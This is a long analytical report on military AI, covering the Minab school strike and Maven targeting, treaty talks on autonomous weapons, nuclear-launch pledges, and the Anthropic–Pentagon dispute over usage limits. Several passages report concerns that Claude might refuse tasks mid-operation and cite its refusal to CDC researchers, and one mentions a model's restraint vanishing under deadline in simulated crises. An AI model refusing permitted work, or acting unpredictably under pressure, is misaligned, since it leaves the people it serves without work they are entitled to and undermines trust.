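More time would have helped little without newer information. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers with old data had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite images with current ones. According to June reporting cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, targeting officials used seven-year-old images that did not show the school. But images that old would date from around 2019, after the walls, pitch and paintwork had already appeared in commercial pictures. Either the military's images were worse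 than those available commercially, or they showed signs of the school that people missed.

### What is established about Minab

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school. The military had evidence almost at once that the school's site had been hit, an American official told the Associated Press (2026), and by mid-March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. In September a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

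According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission applied the duty of precaution and concluded that the Americans knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission also said that they had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources attribute the strike to an out-of-date record and do not mention a commander. The two explanations are compatible, because an old record could have made a false report about a commander look credible, but only the Pentagon's documents could confirm that.

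The claims about the strike differ widely in how well the public evidence supports them.

| Claim | Main support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | UN mission; the preliminary US assessment | Strong |
| The school building was the intended point of impact | UN mission; signs of accurate guided weapons | Strong |
| The targeting database was out of date | Officials from the inquiry; satellite images | Strong |
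| Haste and over-reliance on Maven contributed | The same officials, speaking anonymously | Plausible, but unpublished |
| A civilian-harm review would have prevented the strike | The purpose of such reviews | Unproven |
| AI chose and attacked the school by itself | None | No public evidence |

Human Rights Watch (2026) found signs that the weapons were accurate and ruled out the possibility that they had strayed because their guidance failed. Accuracy made this strike worse, since a Tomahawk that missed the building might have killed fewer children.

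The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting establishes that software independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, says that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. American investigators examined whether AI models were to blame, according to The New York Times (2026). The newspaper also reported that Claude, a language model whose maker has quarrelled with the Pentagon over its military use, helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

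People had the final say and could have stopped the strike, but those who approved it seem to have lacked the one fact that mattered, which a colleague had written down seven years earlier. This falls short of Article 36's standard for meaningful human control, which requires the people who plan an attack to have accurate information about the target. It also makes it harder to decide who should answer for the deaths. The analyst recorded the change in the wrong place, someone failed to correct the database, planners trusted the software, and commanders set the pace. Each can blame the others, and no official has publicly accepted responsibility.

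It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without AI. People can make this kind of mistake without it. In May 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had misidentified the building and military databases listed the embassy at an old address. One intelligence officer had doubts and telephoned colleagues to warn them, but the attack went ahead. But a staff working more slowly in 2026 might have planned fewer strikes for the first day and left the school off the list, or might have noticed the football pitch.

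After the strike, Palantir added functions that search the intelligence again for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, but the source gave no figures, and Palantir has a reputation to repair. If the claim is true, AI could have helped save the school, but only if someone had thought to build the check beforehand.

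### Other strikes in Iran

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blame over-reliance on AI for civilian casualties more generally. Minab is the only case in which officials from an inquiry are known to have described such a link. In other strikes, even the attacker's identity may be in dispute.

The UN mission also attributed to the United States a strike that hit a sports complex in Lamerd on the same day. According to Gulf News, the strike killed 22 civilians. Centcom denies launching any strikes into the city that day. No public evidence connects AI with the attack, and the mission's findings concern the weapon's effects on a civilian area, not the choice of target.

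Journalists documented damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare institutions in Iran. Cooper then said that none of the 38 cases other than Minab involved American munitions, according to a separate Airwars case file (2026). Israel was also bombing Iran, so many of these cases may have nothing to do with Maven, and it would be wrong to count all 39 as failures of American AI. But Centcom has not published the evidence outsiders would need to check its denials.

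### Why nobody can compare error rates

To find out whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate, researchers would need to count wrong strikes among similar targets with and without it. Armed forces hold most of the records needed for that comparison. In October 2026, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report on the school strike in Minab, Iran, until at least after the November midterm elections, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

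One of the few public comparisons covers the much narrower skill of identifying objects. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that human analysts in an American army corps identified objects such as tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven did far worse in snow. The software has probably improved since. The figures also have little bearing on Minab, where the software did not mistake the school for another kind of object. Even a perfect detector would have recognised only a building, and the information about whose it was would still have come from the database.

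Public cases are also a biased sample. Journalists can photograph a destroyed school, but an analyst who removes a school from a target list leaves no visible evidence. Petrov's decision stayed secret for years. Human review may therefore prevent many more disasters than the public knows about, and so may software that flags mistaken targets.

Human judgment is not a reliable baseline either. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts watched the driver's car for about eight hours and mistook him for a terrorist. They had far more time than the officers who checked Lavender's list, but they used it to collect evidence for what they already believed. The military at first defended the strike and admitted the error only after journalists investigated.

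AI can change how many targets an army attacks, so even a fair comparison of error rates would not settle whether it reduces harm to civilians. Suppose that a staff without AI plans 100 strikes and gets 2% of them wrong, while a staff with AI plans 1,000 and gets 1% wrong. The second staff has half the error rate but carries out ten wrong strikes instead of two. Some of the extra strikes might also shorten the war and save lives, but that is even harder to measure.

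Congress may require the Pentagon to disclose some of the missing information. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the Minab report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also covers other investigations of civilian harm. Those reports could explain individual failures, but calculating an error rate would also require the military to disclose how many strikes it had checked and found to be correct.

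## What states say and have agreed

Governments debate and vote on autonomous weapons in public, but their armed forces keep most records of strikes secret. The speeches, votes and agreed texts are good evidence of what a government will sign, but weaker evidence of what its forces do. In November 2026, Ukraine was among the states that supported a new treaty on autonomous weapons or were open to one, while its drones could already complete an attack after losing their radio link. The United States voted against starting treaty negotiations, yet the Pentagon's directive requires most autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials.

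The documents also differ in how far they bind a government. A government can vote for a UN General Assembly resolution without taking on a legal obligation, whereas a treaty would restrict what its parties may build or use. Reservations can be especially informative, because diplomats who insist on recording an exception usually have a specific interest to protect.

### Nearly everyone accepts some human control

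Hardly any government argues in public for weapons that nobody controls. According to a UN transcript, even Russia, the most persistent opponent of new rules, told a UN meeting in September 2026 that human control is an important part of obeying humanitarian law. A week earlier, the parties to the CCW, the convention under which states discuss autonomous weapons, had agreed by consensus that using these weapons lawfully requires "control and human judgment". The parties include Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel.

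Governments disagree about whether the rules must be legally binding and about who decides what counts as control. The second disagreement has large practical consequences for weapons like the people hunter, the imaginary drones that patrol a city and attack anyone who seems armed. If each government sets its own standard, the one that launches the drones can say that a commander controlled them by choosing the city and switching them on. Other governments could still call the patrol illegal under the law of war, but they couldn't point to an agreed minimum that it failed to meet.

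### Governments that do not want a treaty

Russia's delegate said in September that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons, that there are no convincing arguments for extra restrictions, and that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of control for themselves. Russia also wants the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts to remain a place for discussion, and calls talks in any other forum counterproductive. Keeping talks in the CCW suits Russia because it can veto any result there, which it could not do in a conference that decides by vote.

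The United States gives a more constructive reason for avoiding a treaty. At the CCW's 2021 Review Conference, its delegation said that a non-binding text would help clarify what international law requires and would promote standards of responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. In September 2026, the US delegate asked for a multi-year mandate, more meetings each year, and subgroups on particular legal or technical problems. The delegate also proposed voluntary exchanges in which states would explain how they apply the law to autonomous weapons.

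Some of this is reasonable. The experts had run out of time on several questions, and the exchanges could be useful with or without a treaty because governments now reveal little about how they supervise these weapons. But a government that wanted to keep building autonomous weapons without new limits would also ask for more time, so the request is not enough to show which motive is stronger.

Israel's delegate said little in September beyond praising the CCW as the right forum and stressing that the experts' report leaves the nature of any agreement open. India, which gave fuller reasons, wants rules that do not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. It reminded other delegations that states live in "different security realities". India has fought wars with its neighbours China and Pakistan, both of which now have nuclear weapons.

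Turkey stated its objections before the experts adopted their report. According to another UN transcript, its delegate said the work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. Turkey reads the word "must" in the text as restating duties that a state already has. This matters because Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains many of the detailed targeting rules.

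Turkey also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. It exports armed drones, so it has a commercial interest in keeping these secret. However, an inspector checking whether a drone waits for human approval might need to see its source code.

### What China would ban

China supports developing rules within the CCW, and in September its delegate asked only for a mandate that all parties could accept. Unlike Russia, it has also said which weapons it would prohibit. A Chinese working paper of 2022 divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It lists five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

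- it is lethal;
- no person intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of the conditions or the target;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army might want to buy. It would not cover the people hunter if that weapon had an off switch, or the radar hunter, because it destroys itself after two hours.

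The paper's description of acceptable weapons is much stricter. People must always control them and be able to suspend them at any time. A drone that keeps attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio would not meet these conditions, but the ban would not cover it either. The paper therefore leaves a large group of weapons in neither category, probably including most of the systems other governments want to regulate.

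### Britain, France and Germany

Reporting conflicts on whether Britain, France and Germany opposed a binding law. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting, lists all three among the states that opposed one in November and argued for a non-binding agreement instead. But it also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, as were China and Iran.

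Their statements in September may explain the confusion. France said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that it would work towards whatever mandate could win consensus. Germany hoped for a "meaningful instrument", and Britain for a way forward with broad support. None of the three said the result had to be legally binding. A government can be willing to negotiate a text but want it to be voluntary, so reporters could fairly describe the same delegation as open to negotiations and opposed to new law.

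Singapore made the best argument for this cautious position. Its delegate accepted that many states see a binding treaty as the "gold standard", but said a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. This is a serious objection to a quick treaty, but it rests on the assumption that those states will join a better agreement later, and after more than ten years of talks there is little sign that they will.

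### Governments that want a treaty

Seven states led the push for negotiations in 2026: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Austria's main legal argument is that, without common rules, each government will interpret the law differently, which will weaken it. Brazil wants a new protocol to the CCW and said beforehand that merely continuing the experts' discussions would be unacceptable. Mexico argued that the experts had already identified what needs regulation, so the remaining disagreements were a reason to negotiate.

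Supporters of a treaty disagree on some points. Norway and Switzerland would combine binding rules with voluntary guidelines. Panama, impatient for negotiations, suggested that the experts meet for no more than five days a year instead of ten if they had no mandate to negotiate. South Africa also wanted negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW.

The ICRC's delegate made the same case in September, telling the meeting repeatedly that the experts' mandate was over and that the only sensible next step was to write the treaty. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published in June, describes autonomous weapons as already a reality and spreading fast.

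In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Delegates still cited that deadline in *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Guterres' reason is as much moral as legal, and Fox News' *UN revisits 'killer robot' regulations as concerns about AI-controlled weapons grow* quotes him calling machines that can take lives without human control "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant".

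Pope Leo XIV has also called for strong and binding rules. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, he accused political and military leaders of shirking responsibility by delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. His predecessor, Francis, told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to kill a human being. Unlike Guterres and the ICRC, who cannot vote in the CCW, the Holy See is a party, so its diplomats formally have the same power to block a decision as Russia's.

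### How consensus shapes the result

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. States that want a treaty therefore have to satisfy even the government that wants the least, and the text tends to end up close to what that government will tolerate. Under majority voting, they would only need to win over enough undecided governments.

In principle both sides have a veto, and Brazil could have blocked a weak mandate just as Russia could block a strong one. But Russia's veto is more useful, because Russia does not want new rules and there will be none if the talks collapse. Brazil would then lose the only process that includes all the major military powers, so its threat to walk away is less believable.

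The rule covers procedure as well as substance. In November 2025, the parties finished their annual meeting in 31 minutes by skipping the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. The president said he had taken the post on the understanding that the meeting would be this short.

One advantage of consensus is that when Russia and the United States accept a sentence, even a weak one, other governments can quote it back to them. In September, for example, the experts adopted a definition of an autonomous weapon, which states had failed to agree on for years. The governments that build these weapons have now accepted the same definition as their critics.

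### From September to November 2026

The experts finished their report on 4 September. Its provisions were less demanding of states than those in the drafts, and Human Rights Watch (2026) blames several governments, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to provisions with wide support. Austria's delegate likewise complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Still, more than 70 states were ready to use the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a research project of the campaign Stop Killer Robots. A year earlier, Brazil had spoken for 42 states that held this view.

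The report left the next step to the Review Conference in November, and two proposals were ready by late October. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both. The group of seven wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. His plan would have given negotiators 30 days over two years, the same number the experts had just had over three. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for international law, so his emphasis is not neutral, but he quotes the documents directly.

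On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

The committee had asked for less in its 2025 resolution, which 156 states supported and which urged the experts to complete their work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots 2025). In December 2024 the full Assembly had passed a resolution that set up a separate meeting on autonomous weapons in New York. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), 166 states voted for it and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The United States has therefore moved into open opposition since that vote. Over the same period it changed presidents and the resolutions became more demanding, and we can't tell from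 the votes alone which mattered more.

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that Russian objections to the rules of procedure then forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president because several states that are not parties had been excluded from the negotiations. The delegates agreed on a mandate in the early hours of Saturday 21 November, after negotiating over a few words for much of the night.

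The most important of these words was "negotiate". Løvold (2026) says in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said only that some delegations had objected. Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally in the headline, which may be unfair. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. But the United States also opposed binding rules.

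### What the new mandate settles

The mandate runs for two years. Its wording is easier to judge when compared with that of earlier mandates. The 2021 text comes from the UN (2022), and Løvold quotes both texts from 2026.

| Decision | What the experts had to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", with its legal nature left open |
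| October 2026, Schialer's proposal (not adopted) | Negotiate, and complete a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| November 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts' mandate was to "elaborate" some measures in 2021 and the parts of an agreement in 2023, and it is now to "elaborate" the agreement itself. Stop Killer Robots complained of the 2023 mandate, in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), that the group would only keep gathering ideas. That complaint would be too harsh this time, because experts who have to produce a complete text will need to negotiate its wording, whatever the mandate calls the work.

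The missing reference to negotiation still matters, because a government that has agreed to negotiate finds it harder to claim later that it was only exploring options. The mandate also leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The experts may recommend that it become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both the experts and then the parties would have to agree to that by consensus, which would give Russia at least two more chances to block it.

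Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that the glass could look half full or half empty. She urged governments to start work the following Monday. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That assessment seems about right, since the states that want a treaty kept the process going and got a date, but their opponents accepted no restrictions on any weapon.

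### Ways around a veto

If the CCW fails again in 2028, states that want a treaty could write one elsewhere. Groups of governments frustrated with slow progress in the CCW did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Stop Killer Robots suggested a similar course after the 2021 Review Conference, when it called the CCW a dead end.

These precedents are mixed. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. The mine ban still greatly reduced the production and trade of mines, and for years even the United States mostly followed it. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all withdrew from the ban after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because they wanted mines to defend their borders. A treaty on autonomous weapons might face the same pressure, since few of the states that now support one most strongly expect to fight a major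 war soon.

States could also pursue a treaty through the UN General Assembly. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Within a week, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The October 2026 vote suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons could also pass there.

Panama has pointed out that under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. A single state could not block the conference, but it could probably still block the adoption of a protocol, because the article refers to the full participation of all the states present, and parties usually read that as requiring consensus.

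### Nuclear launch

States have been more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons than to agree on rules for drones. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. In its defence AI strategy that year, Britain also promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI.

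China endorsed part of this on 16 November 2024, when presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined any of these statements.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the earlier American, British and French text also covers actions critical to informing that decision. If software wrongly reported five incoming missiles, as the Soviet satellites did in 1983, and the president then ordered a launch, the Lima statement would not have been broken, because a person made the decision. The earlier text would at least require people to be involved in producing the warning, but it doesn't specify how much they must know or what they should do if they doubt the software.

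American law adds little. The defence act for 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This guides the armed forces but carries no penalty for ignoring it. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have denied federal money for any system that launches a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

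Nuclear states have fairly clear reasons to make this promise. Their leaders do not want to hand their most important power to a machine, and a nuclear force that can survive a first strike gives them less reason to hurry. A country that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of an attack has more reason to automate. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if an attack had destroyed the leadership, although former Soviet officers have said that a small crew in a bunker would still have had to send the order.

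Outsiders cannot check these pledges, because no nuclear power would let a rival examine its command system. The pledges are useful mainly as a public standard, since an officer or legislator who learns of a plan to automate a launch can object that the government has promised not to.

### The REAIM summits

The CCW talks cover only autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender, which have been used in far more strikes. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to connect the talks with broader discussions of military AI. Those discussions have taken place mainly at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023.

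The summits produce voluntary texts that governments can decline to sign. Unlike in the CCW, a single objector can't block a text, but the countries that matter most can stay out. The following table shows how support has changed.

| Summit | Text | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
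| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to action | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China |

The United States used the first summit to launch its own voluntary political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states later endorsed. It declined to sign the 2026 text, even though that was also voluntary, the kind of agreement Washington says it prefers to a treaty. The 2026 text set out 20 principles, which affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine accepted them.

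Support may have fallen partly because governments that will sign a short appeal may hesitate over more detailed principles. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, gave another explanation at the summit in A Coruña. He said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits, but not limits that would hold them back while their adversaries went ahead.

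## What AI companies will and will not permit

Governments have agreed on few limits for military AI, so some of the strictest have come from the companies that sell it. A company can restrict its customers through a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and which the customer accepts by contract. It can also train its model to refuse certain requests. In 2026 a dispute over such limits reached two federal courts. The parties were Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

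### The contract and the new demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that summer it made similar deals with OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The fullest public account of what followed is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California.

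Anthropic's policy for the Department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy and relied on the Department to follow it. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, or change or switch off a model that the Department is already running.

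In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. That wording could cover an autonomous weapon that passed the Pentagon's reviews, because American policy does not require a person to approve each attack.

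Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026) lists several accounts of why the talks then failed. In one, Anthropic asked whether the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. In another, officials disliked Anthropic's answers about a hypothetical automated missile defence. According to a leaked Anthropic memo, the cause was a disagreement over analysing data bought in bulk.

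On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

### Anthropic's reasons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued mainly that current models are not reliable enough. Language models sometimes do things their makers did not intend, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. In emails to Emil Michael, the Department's technology chief, Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said Anthropic based the limits on what it knew about its models' failures and was not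 second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations.

Amodei objected to mass surveillance for different reasons, arguing that existing law does not account for what AI makes possible and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

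The claim about reliability is plausible. In Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises, for example, one model's restraint largely disappeared when it faced a deadline. But the Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, so the Department could reply that it would find an unreliable model itself. The argument would also no longer apply if models became reliable enough, whereas a better model would make mass surveillance more effective. Anthropic also gave a reason besides reliability, telling the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

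### The Department's reasons

The Department argued that officials who answer to voters, not a supplier, must decide which lawful operations go ahead. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over the military's operational decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only brief supporting the government in the appeal, said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

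Officials also feared that Claude might refuse a task in the middle of an operation and that people might die as a result. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. An officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael added that a language model is a "black box", so the Department has to trust whoever trained it.

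This is a strong argument against any limit that requires the Department to get a supplier's permission during a battle, but a weaker one against a limit that both sides know beforehand, because the Department can plan around it or buy another model. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. There is also some doubt about whether the terms forbid weapons development. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael says they do, but RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic allowed it.

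### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
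|---|---|---|
| Risk defined by the law | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Department acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes, and any lapses were harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down, along with the wider bans | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

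The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks, even if it does so with "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), she thought that FASCSA also requires malicious intent.

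The majority's reading could cover many suppliers. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection.

The judges also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. The majority in Washington relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed an overseas operation. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had raised a question with a contractor, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

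Lin wrote that the Department is free to choose its AI supplier, and the Washington court held that the Department may exclude a supplier that rejects its terms. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

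The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit probably will, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

For now, the Department can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that Lin's injunction still blocks the other designation and that contractors need not remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Michael said on 20 November that the Department was not using Claude for "war activities".

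### What other companies allow

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The contract language it published allows the Department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to the Pentagon's own flexible rules.

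OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud. This limit is more practical, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though OpenAI was a rival that had just won the business his company lost.

Google has moved furthest from its earlier position. In 2018 it promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both promises from its AI principles in February 2025, and two executives wrote that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil in December 2025.

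The acceptable use policy that xAI published in 2025 forbids using the company's models to develop weapons of mass destruction but has no separate rule on autonomous weapons. Musk signed a pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge was only morally binding, and because he made it personally, customers can infer little from it about what xAI will sell.

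Palantir and Anduril were founded to work with governments, and their leaders reject the idea that technology companies should set the limits. In the prospectus for Palantir's 2020 stock market listing, chief executive Alex Karp questioned whether a small group of Silicon Valley engineers should decide society's most consequential moral issues. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, says there is no moral high ground in a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a tank. He is right about the landmine, but distinguishing targets better than a landmine does is a low standard for a new weapon.

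### What employees have asked for

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System, and to promise never to build technology for war. Google let the contract expire in response, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir.

An open letter in February 2026 asked for much less. In it, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Department use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The 2018 protest had shown that the Department can switch suppliers when one company refuses, and the employees were trying to prevent this by getting all the companies to refuse.

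Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief for Anthropic in Washington, and 38 people who work at major AI companies supported it in court in San Francisco. The San Francisco group argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage open debate among the people who best understand how the technology could go wrong. Such letters and briefs show that some informed people object. But people who agree with the Department have less reason to organise one, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to opinion inside the companies.

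### Who should set the limits

The dispute raises a question that neither ruling settles, which is whether limits on military AI should come from companies, commanders, courts or legislatures.

Companies often know best where their models fail. But nobody elected Amodei, and a limit set by one company ends when the company drops it, as Google did, or when the customer finds another supplier. Most people who welcome Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would probably object if a supplier barred their government from using its AI to defend an ally.

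Commanders know the mission and are accountable for obeying the law of war. They can impose limits immediately, for example by requiring an officer to approve each target. But they are under pressure to act fast, which led to some of the errors before the Minab school strike.

Courts can stop a government from punishing a critic but are badly placed to decide how much autonomy a drone should have. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against having courts manage how the Department obtains vital AI during a war.

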